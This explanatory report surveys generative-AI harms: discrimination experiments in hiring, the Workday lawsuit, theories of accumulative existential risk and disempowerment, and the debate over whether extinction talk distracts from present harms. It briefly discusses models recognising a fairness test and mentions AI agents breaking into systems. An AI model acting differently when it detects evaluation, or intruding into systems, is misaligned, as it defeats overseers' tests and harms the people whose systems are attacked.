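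A single judge made this ruling at first instance. As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court (PPC Land, 2026), and Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the annulled fine was the only final decision any European authority had reached on the launch of ChatGPT. The Forum has questioned the size of the fine but considers the Garante's findings hard to dispute on the merits. It also argues that the authorities achieved more by intervening early than by imposing penalties, since the 2023 block led to changes in ChatGPT within weeks. The judgment leaves some room for early intervention, because the GDPR still lets any national authority take provisional measures when people's rights urgently need protection, even if another country's authority leads the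 case.

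## How does generative AI discriminate now?

Discrimination by generative AI is harder for the person affected to notice than a privacy violation, such as a chatbot reciting her address. If a language model turns down an applicant because of her age, the rejection looks the same to her as one for a missing qualification. Discrimination can usually be detected only by comparing many decisions, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

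### Stereotypes, decisions and older software

A chatbot that writes a story about a surgeon and a nurse may make the surgeon a man and the nurse a woman. Such stereotyped output can insult people and feed prejudice. Unlike stereotyped output, an unequal decision can directly keep someone from getting a job, for example when a model gives the same CV a lower score under a woman's name. Stereotypes are a reason to suspect unequal decisions, but they don't prove them. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) points out that audits often show which groups a model links to which occupations without showing that the links affect any decision.

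People also blame generative AI for the failures of older predictive systems. A predictive system, such as Epic's sepsis-detection tool, learns from past cases to produce a score for one narrow purpose. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the recruitment company pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and for each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 of the client's current employees played from how random people in its database did. If those employees were mostly of one race, the model could learn habits of play that happen to be more common in that race. An employer can reduce this problem by choosing different employees as examples, but it can't choose the vast body of text that a language model learned from before the employer used it.

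### How bias enters a language model

Discrimination starts with the training text. If that text mentions young programmers far more often than old ones, a model learns to give a higher probability to words that fit a young programmer, and the same probabilities can change which of two CVs it chooses. This can happen even if the text contains nothing hostile about older people.

Developers then train the model on example answers and human ratings, which can remove some biases and add others. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models before and after this training. Each version chose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The candidates' names signalled race and sex, and their graduation dates signalled age. After the training, all ten models favoured younger candidates, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. The training lowered older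 candidates' chances by 3.6 points on average, and lowered them in eight of the ten models.

For one family of models, Bone and colleagues could also examine the intermediate stages of training. Most of the age bias seemed to come from training on example answers, before any human ratings were used. That stage also improved the model's ability to pick candidates with suitable skills the most, so a developer can't simply leave it out. Some of the age gap may not be prejudice, though, because an early graduation date on an otherwise identical profile could suggest a long career with few accomplishments.

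An employer's wording of a job advert can also affect how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six models with differently worded adverts. "Agentic" wording, which stresses traits such as ambition and assertiveness, lowered female candidates' scores, with an effect size of 0.31 (0 means no difference and 1 means every comparison goes the same way). Wording with coded hints about who belongs lowered non-White candidates' scores much more (0.65 to 0.76). Most of this effect depended on prompts that stated the candidate's group outright, which few real CVs do.

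Bias can also come from how an employer uses the model. Roy and colleagues found that when a model compares two CVs, its choice depends significantly on which one it reads first. An employer that always lists applicants alphabetically could therefore unintentionally disadvantage people with certain surnames. Human review is only a partial remedy. In an experiment Roy and colleagues cite, biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of the people who reviewed them.

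### The four-fifths test

In American employment practice, auditors measure unequal outcomes by dividing each group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who pass) by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 applicants from group A pass and 35 of 100 from group B, group B's ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. A ratio below 0.80, or four fifths, is a warning sign.

The gap must also be too large to be a likely accident. Auditors check this with

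z = (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>A</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>B</sub>))

where *s* is a group's selection rate, *n* is its number of applicants and *p* is the share of all applicants who pass. A value of at least 1.96 means that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than about 5% of the time.

| Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio | z | Does the test flag it? |
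| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | 2.1 | Yes |
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.0 | No, chance could explain the gap |
| 98 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.82 | 4.1 | No, although B's applicants fail ten times as often |

A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, since an employer may have a good reason for a requirement that fewer people in one group meet. The test can also miss discrimination. In the largest field experiment on American hiring, researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 big companies, and the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applications with White-sounding names than for those with Black-sounding names. Callback rates were around 24%, so the ratio was about 0.94, and the test would not have flagged the discrimination that the experiment clearly detected.

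Pooling results across positions can hide large gaps. Across all positions at pymetrics, 58.3% of White and 52.5% of Black applicants passed, a ratio of 0.90, which comfortably passes the test. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. They argue that auditors should always check each position separately, but guidance for New York City's law on hiring audits lets a vendor pool figures from several employers. Calculating the ratio also requires knowing each applicant's group, and about 60% of applicants had not stated their race.

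### What experiments on language models find

Most experiments use that field study's method. Researchers give a model pairs of applications that differ only in the name and check whether it treats them differently. Audits from 2024 often found that it did. Roy and colleagues' review of this work lists racial and gender disparities in how GPT models ranked CVs, and similar results for software that matches CVs to job adverts.

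Those findings no longer describe most current models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite candidates for a telephone interview, using about 6,000 real job adverts and 24,024 pairs of applications per model. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, a slightly larger gap than in the field experiment with human recruiters. All 13 models from 2024 or later either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points in a small Llama model. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, whereas ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

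Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' further training caused the reversal, but they couldn't test this directly because they compared finished models. They also tested only one model from 2023, so their results are weak evidence about that generation. As they point out, a screener that favours Black applicants because of their names fails the standard of equal treatment too.

Evidence on lending and health care is thinner. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, credit files and emergency patients. In 40,726 requests, the models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the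 gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points against Black applicants to 0.2 in their favour. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any difference measured between groups.

The null result is strongest for hiring, where Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty of more than about a twentieth of a place for Black names. Their rankings were less precise in lending and emergency care, so they could have missed small penalties there. They also used only 12 basic profiles in each field.

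The result on names is unlikely to come from models recognising the test and behaving better because of it. When the four candidates were identical except for their names, models described the task as a test of fairness 89% of the time without prompting. When Vohra and Ravikiran hid the comparison among candidates of different quality, models gave that description unprompted only 2% of the time and still showed no reliable racial gap.

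The evidence is more mixed outside the United States. Roy and colleagues tested four models on 210 CVs and found little or no bias based on race, ethnicity or Indian surnames that signal caste. One earlier Indian study found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, while another found no significant effect of caste, sex or region in interview transcripts.

Together, the experiments no longer support the general claim that leading models mark applicants down for having a Black or female name. The result on age is more worrying, although Bone and colleagues tested only open models small enough to run on a single chip. Researchers test names more often than any other cue, so developers may have fixed this problem first, but applications can reveal a person's background in many other ways.

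### Why hidden associations survive safety training

The best-known evidence for such hidden cues is a 2024 study of dialect by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. They showed language models text in African American English or standard American English and asked them to judge the writer, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, although some of them gave mostly favourable descriptions when asked about Black people directly. Vohra and Ravikiran cite the study for this contrast and warn that their own result on names may not hold for dialect.

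The contrast makes sense given how safety training works. Human raters mark down answers they find offensive, so the model becomes less likely to produce slurs and openly racist claims. But a rater who reads a polite assessment that gives a candidate six out of ten cannot know that the same candidate would have got seven had they used another dialect. The rater therefore has no reason to mark the answer down, and the association behind it remains.

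Developers can train against such a gap if they test for it, for example by comparing the model's answers to matched applications. But they can't test every accent, school, hobby and career break that might reveal a protected trait, so a model may pass a test that uses names and still mark down people who write in a dialect. Results from 2024 may not describe the newest models, since the results on names changed so much between generations.

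### When many employers use the same model

Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a certain applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3<sup>10</sup>, or about 6 in a million. If all ten rely on one model that gives them all the same answer, the chance is 30%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the applicant can't count on another employer to correct the error.

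Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes. At pymetrics, 4% of the people who applied to ten positions failed at all ten. If each position had independently rejected half of its applicants, the figure would have been about 0.1%. In the field experiment with 108 companies, however, Bommasani and colleagues found that the number of people rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. One reason for the difference is that pymetrics reused applicants' game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them in later applications.

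Language models could create a similar pattern without any shared test results. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as shut out if at least nine of their ten models would call them less than half the time. The share of candidates shut out rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% after the further training, when it was 20.1% in the older group and 14.5% in the younger one. Much of the overall rise came from models agreeing about who was qualified, which isn't necessarily an error. Differences between demographic groups are harder to excuse, because Bone and colleagues gave every group the same qualifications.

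Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports simulations in which somewhat more applicants were rejected everywhere they applied when firms all chose models from one company, or all chose the latest models, than when firms chose at random. A market with many software vendors may thus offer less variety than it seems to if the vendors build on the same few models.

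*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) presents the objection that a shared ranking need not exclude anyone if there are enough jobs. If firms take turns hiring the best remaining candidate, anyone the first firm passes over moves up the list for the next. The objection is weaker where software applies a cut-off, as pymetrics did, because an applicant below the cut-off stays there even after the people above it have found work. And where applicants outnumber jobs, a shared ranking leaves the same people at the bottom each time.

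When Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 495 of its models on 939 applicants, every applicant passed at least 52, so none was unemployable. But people don't apply for hundreds of jobs. To bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 1 in 1,000, applicants needed about 25 applications, instead of the 10 they would have needed if the models' decisions had been independent.

### Mobley v. Workday and the problem of proof

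The leading court case on such software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was turned down every time, sometimes within hours.

Research on language models often mentions the Workday case, as Gao and colleagues do in their introduction, but the three features in dispute, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), are scoring and matching tools, not generative AI. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job advert, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a position, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new one. A ruling could still matter to companies that sell screening software built on language models, because it may decide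 whether a vendor is liable at all.

According to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025), Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but let Mobley argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent and that its tools had a "disparate impact". In American law, a practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did.

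On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of an expanded version of the lawsuit. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that it includes the claim that the software relies on "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which can put disabled people at a disadvantage. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent everyone affected by the alleged race, sex, age or disability discrimination, potentially millions of people. On 10 November Workday opposed this and also asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

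The parties are now disputing whether one trial can answer the question for everybody. The plaintiffs say it can because Workday applied the same screening logic across its customers, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday replies that each customer chooses whether to switch the features on and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence that its software scored most of the 15,000. It also says that the applicants report the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that didn't. But most applications fail anyway, so a list of failures is little use without comparing the success rates of different groups.

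Nobody has been able to make that comparison for age. Workday says the records the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert didn't analyse the effect on older people. The company also told ITPro that its technology "looks only at job qualifications". That could be true without refuting the claim, since the games at pymetrics contained no racial information and some positions still failed the four-fifths test.

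The law is another obstacle. Workday has argued that the federal age law gives job applicants no claim for disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts have taken that view in other cases, HR Dive reports. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, so such cases now depend mostly on private plaintiffs (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). Experts say there have been so few lawsuits partly because applicants often don't know that an employer used AI (Boursorama, *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*). *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent cases which show that an employer can win without the court deciding whether AI played a part.

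A lawsuit over a language model would raise further problems. An outsider can test the public version of a model, but not the employer's instructions, cut-off score or ordering of candidates, all of which can affect the result. The employer may also have replaced the model by the time the case reaches court. The model's explanation of its answer wouldn't settle the matter, because research cited by Roy and colleagues shows that such explanations need not reflect what produced the answer. The most useful evidence would come from rerunning the employer's system on the same applications with only one trait changed, but a plaintiff would need the company's cooperation or a court order to do this.

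## Can present harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

Most people who discuss the dangers of AI treat extinction separately from violations of privacy and equal treatment. Geoffrey Hinton said in a 2023 interview that his concerns "are different" from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". The philosopher Kasirzadeh cites the interview as an example of this division in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She thinks the division is mistaken and that some present harms could be the early stages of an existential catastrophe.

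### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses:

- **Decisive risk.** Existential risks from superintelligence concern possible "abrupt large-scale events" that make humanity extinct or cause an unrecoverable decline in its potential.
- **Accumulative risk.** Existential risks from AI result from a build-up of "smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time". Together these gradually weaken systemic resilience (the ability of society's connected systems to absorb shocks) "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

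The classic argument about an AI that escapes human control belongs to the first route. Both routes can end suddenly, but a healthier society would have survived the final shock in the second.

She illustrates the second with a story set in 2040, which goes roughly like this:

1. AI assistants spread personalised propaganda and deepfakes until people can barely hold a rational public debate.
2. Criminals break into badly protected household devices, first to steal identities and later to attack power grids.
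3. Democracies as well as dictatorships use AI to watch their citizens. People censor themselves even when nobody is watching, and they lose trust in institutions.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. The distrust from the earlier steps hampers repairs, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

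Systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, links these steps by tracing how a disturbance begins, spreads and grows through feedback. For example, a government that increases surveillance may provoke resistance and respond with still more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time. Near a critical threshold, even a small disturbance can cause an abrupt change. This is a good reason to assess harms together, but it isn't evidence that any real society is near such a threshold. Kasirzadeh offers no measurements and leaves simulations to future work.

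However numerous or connected present harms are, they add up to an existential catastrophe only if they outpace repairs and lead to a collapse from which people never recover. To illustrate the first condition with invented numbers, suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience, AI-related disruptions remove 5 a year, and repairs restore 3. After 30 years it has 40 units left, and a shock of 50, which it could once have survived, brings it down. If repairs restore 5 a year, it survives the same shock in any year.

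### Making other dangers worse

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make a more modest claim in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, even if it isn't an existential risk itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to use nuclear weapons or build worse ones.

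Their work predates ChatGPT, so most of their examples involve social media feeds and facial recognition. If a feed spreads false claims about vaccines, fewer people may get vaccinated, and a deadly pandemic becomes harder to stop. AI only raises the odds of catastrophe in this example, since the virus causes the deaths. This is easier to believe than Kasirzadeh's story because society doesn't have to collapse first, but AI's contribution is also harder to isolate.

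Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think surveillance, by contrast, could lead directly to a stable repressive regime, which would itself be an existential catastrophe under Toby Ord's definition. They still rate this route "of less concern" than tension between states, which worsens five of the six sources of risk they consider, while surveillance affects only one. They admit that such comparisons are speculative. Surveillance could matter more if the evidence for its one route is strong and the evidence for the other five is weak.

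### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that requires neither a trigger nor an AI that seeks power. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems depend on people. Labour earns about 60% of American GDP, governments live on taxes from workers, and even dictators need obedient soldiers and police.

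If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human staff lose to competitors that use AI, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. As governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, they have less reason to care what citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their populations.

Remedies can also backfire. If the state supports everyone who loses their job, people still have an income, but the state gains economic power over them. They could end up living comfortably without influencing anything important or, worse, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy until they can't meet basic needs.

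Privacy matters in this account because surveillance would help a state stop protests before they grow. Discrimination appears only as a historical example of how culture can justify unjust laws and economic arrangements. Kulveit and colleagues present an argument rather than measurements, and its main premise is that AI will replace human labour across almost the whole economy. If people keep a large share of the work that states and companies need, most of the argument fails.

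### The erosion of judgement

In his 2023 Scientific American essay *AI Is an Existential Threat*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits argues that people who let algorithms decide whom to hire or who should get a loan will gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves. He calls this danger existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense", meaning that the species would survive but people would lose abilities they consider essential to being human.

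By Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, such a loss is an existential risk only if it is so deep and lasting that it ruins humanity's prospects. Eisikovits's essay also dismisses the idea that AI could plan and carry out harmful schemes. The break-ins of 2026 have made that dismissal hard to maintain, but the essay's point about judgement doesn't depend on it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether people are handing over their judgement to AI. The study used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages and apparently sent them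 unchanged, and a few later regretted it.

That rate is low, but ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million weekly users, so the same rate there could mean a great many conversations. Users also tended to rate the risky conversations more highly than others, so a company that trains its models on such ratings could make the problem worse. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations with user feedback, though the mix of people who send feedback may have changed.

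Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. Two of the four work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. Unlike Eisikovits, they distinguish losing a skill from losing control. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars still controls where they go. Losing the ability to notice that the GPS is wrong would be more serious.

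### How the four accounts treat privacy and discrimination

| Account | How it ends | Privacy | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kasirzadeh | Society collapses after a trigger | Surveillance and data theft weaken trust and security | Discriminatory profiling deepens inequality |
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Another danger becomes more likely, or a repressive regime becomes permanent | Surveillance gives the state more power over citizens | No route to catastrophe |
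| Kulveit and colleagues | People permanently lose influence | Surveillance helps the state prevent protest | A historical example only |
| Eisikovits | Humanity survives with poorer judgement | Not discussed | A big problem, but "hardly cataclysmic" |

### Collapse or injustice?

Kasirzadeh's story depends on the cyberattack, because nothing else in it triggers the collapse. If the discriminatory profiling were removed, the cyberattack, mass unemployment and wars could still bring society down. Surveillance and manipulation contribute more than discrimination, because the distrust they create makes it harder to recover from the blackout. But the most destructive parts are cyberattacks and war, which few people would call minor present harms.

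History also counts against a direct route from discrimination to collapse. Apartheid in South Africa was a monstrous injustice that lasted more than four decades, but the country did not collapse and apartheid eventually ended. A worldwide caste order that nobody could ever overturn would be an existential catastrophe, but its permanence would come from the rulers' grip on power rather than from the discrimination itself.

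Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it isn't evidence that the damage would be permanent.

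In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) goes further with a sociological critique. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that feedback in their scenarios only makes things worse, whereas real people organise, protest and change the rules.

The present harms include small examples of such correction. Italy's block on ChatGPT led to changes within weeks, and researchers who measured a bias against Black-sounding names in GPT-3.5 did not find it in most of the newer models they tested. These were easy cases, because one authority could block one product and researchers knew which names to test. No comparable intervention has stopped governments from buying surveillance software.

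I think Jedlička overstates how completely the two accounts ignore resistance. Kasirzadeh's surveillance loop includes citizens who resist. Kulveit's group asks directly whether people would notice and stop the process, and answers that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politicians and public opinion. So the dispute is about whether resistance would keep up with the damage. Jedlička's own view is not entirely reassuring either, because he expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

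### Could anyone refute it?

An accumulative hypothesis needs a threshold, or its supporters can treat every year without a collapse as another year of accumulation. Kasirzadeh lists what could help set one, such as historical trends, expert consensus and continuous monitoring, but says the actual values are beyond the scope of her work. She answers the complaint that her model is too complex to be useful by pointing out that the world is complex too, but a realistic model can still be impossible to test.

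The investor Marc Andreessen makes a similar complaint about claims that superintelligence will destroy humanity. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument that these claims are religious speculation rather than science because they offer no testable hypotheses. He is talking about decisive risk, but his objection applies at least as well to accumulative risk. A takeover by a superintelligence would be recognisable, while a slow decline could have many causes.

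Researchers can test the steps that are supposed to lead to a final collapse, though not the collapse itself. If AI-generated disinformation weakens resilience, then when similar power cuts hit two otherwise similar regions, the one with more disinformation should recover more slowly. Repeated failure to find such a difference would count against Kasirzadeh's account. For gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they don't yet know what level would mark a point of no return.

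Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain that even the early steps are hard to establish. If someone becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be the cause, or the person may have turned to it out of loneliness. An average can also hide a small group that is badly harmed. They want researchers to specify the harmful outcome, follow people over time and make suitable comparisons. Such a study would suit their privacy example, in which details that a user shares for unrelated tasks can reveal much more once someone combines them.

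### Does the word "existential" help the victims?

Kasirzadeh hopes that treating the harms as connected will stop separate groups of regulators and researchers from overlooking some of them. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses her hypothesis to argue that AI safety researchers should pay attention to lost prosperity and impaired learning, because these could worsen polarisation and eventually contribute to catastrophe. This argument gives people who care mainly about existential risk a reason to care about workers.

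The trouble is that the workers' claim to attention then depends on a forecast. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as the murderer of his sons, was wronged whether or not this leads to anything larger. If the forecast is wrong, or if someone ranks harms by how much they contribute to extinction, his case drops to the bottom of the list, and so does the case of an applicant whom a model marks down because of her age.

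One reply is Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's view that present harms may worsen existential risks "over and above" the damage they already do, so the link to existential risk adds to the original reason to act. This position is consistent but hard to maintain in practice, since an agency that funds work on existential risk will naturally ask how much each project reduces that risk. Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty by arguing that harms accumulate and deserve serious attention, without claiming that they are existential. This seems the better approach for most harms to privacy and equal treatment, because victims can make their case without defending a theory of civilisational collapse.

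### The strongest and weakest links

Mass surveillance that serves entrenched power has the best-supported link to a lasting loss of human control. It directly strengthens whoever already governs, so the link doesn't depend on a chain of coincidences. Steven Feldstein's research, cited by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, found AI surveillance in every major region, under governments from closed autocracies to advanced democracies. Kasirzadeh points to spyware campaigns against opposition politicians in Greece and civil society groups in Poland, and to research in Uganda and Zimbabwe on how surveillance leads people to censor themselves.

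Little of that evidence concerns generative AI, but language models remove an old limit on surveillance, the need for people to read what others write. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more informers. A language model can sort through millions of messages, and researchers have already used them to match anonymous posts to named people.

The East German state fell despite its surveillance. In October 1989, its security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march in Leipzig. Kulveit and colleagues fear that an automated force would remove this protection because nobody would be left to refuse an order. This is still a prediction, and the existing evidence shows that surveillance spreads and intimidates people, but not that it makes any government permanent. In 2023, Polish voters removed the party that had governed during the spyware campaign.

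Manipulation and deepfakes have the next strongest link to existential catastrophe. They could plausibly weaken a society's response to a pandemic or a war, but AI's effect is hard to separate from that of ordinary propaganda. The link is weakest for harms that affect people one by one and give nobody lasting power, such as an invented biography, a leaked chat or a biased score on a CV. Discrimination is more relevant to lasting control when a government uses it to decide whom to watch, as when software flags one ethnic group for constant monitoring.

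## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction argument spread in June 2023, within weeks of the Statement on AI Risk. That month *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price quotes its conclusion in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023): "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Nature's editors thought such talk encourages countries to race for an all-powerful technology, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. They also thought it allows a small group of executives and technologists to dominate the debate.

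Timnit Gebru was blunter at the RightsCon conference the same month. According to Swoboda and colleagues, she called the warnings a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies and questioned the credibility of anyone who switches from praising AI to warning about it.

Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Emily Bender made the case at greater length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. In their view, AI companies publish pseudoscientific reports that direct regulators to imaginary scenarios instead. As an example of the result, they cite the "toothless" voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023.

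Hanna and Bender argue, in part, that language models can't reason and that all-powerful machines are a fantasy. If so, attention to extinction is wasted even if it takes nothing away from other problems. They compare the models to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. That comparison poorly describes the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but Hanna and Bender could still be right about present harms. They could also be right that people and institutions do less about those harms when they hear more about extinction, which researchers can test.

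Price asks why people shouldn't care about both. One answer, from the Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, is that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. They were worried about attention to climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, not privacy. But limited attention doesn't determine which subject gets less of it. A newspaper that runs a story on extinction may drop one about football. It may also assign a reporter to AI who then discovers biased hiring software.

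### Four supposed effects

Swoboda and colleagues break the argument down into premises. As they reconstruct it, talk of extinction has to have these effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their proposals on future AI.

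Another premise of the argument is that these effects, if they occur, distract from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. They aren't neutral observers, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings about extinction caused this growth, and offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT both attracted investors and alarmed people. That is plausible, though nobody can observe how much investors would have spent without the warnings. More investment also needn't hurt the victims of present harms, since a richer company can hire more privacy engineers, though nothing obliges it to.

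Executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the Statement. Swoboda and colleagues argue that executives owe their influence to money and power they already had, and that in industries such as tobacco and energy they have typically used it to play down risks. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because an AI company can present its product's danger as proof of its ability, which a tobacco company could never do with cancer.

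There is little evidence on whether companies steer discussion towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024, and Google took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that did this would presumably prefer that nobody discussed any of its harms. But the Gemini images were embarrassing and visible to any user. Companies have much less reason to bring up a biased CV score or a memorised address that nobody has noticed, so talk of the future could still be convenient for them.

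As for politicians, Swoboda and colleagues point to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

They concede that some distraction is possible. Someone who worries about bias may want to spend money on cleaning the training data, while someone who worries about extinction may think this does nothing for the larger problem. They don't estimate how often such conflicts arise. Their evidence ends in 2024 and mostly shows that attention to present harms didn't fall. Attention might have risen faster without the talk of extinction.

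### Three experiments with headlines

The best direct evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

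In each experiment, one group of participants read five news headlines, with short lead texts, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about its immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't influence the answers.

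Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on one or more of these measures:

- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI will cause the outcome or be capable of causing it
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened

In Study 1, on 1 February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans about capability. They then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2, on 21 May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about each separately. In Study 3, on 13 June, they asked 4,800 Americans all the questions.

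The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, some of which would look significant by chance, and the adjusted P value accounts for this. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
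| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
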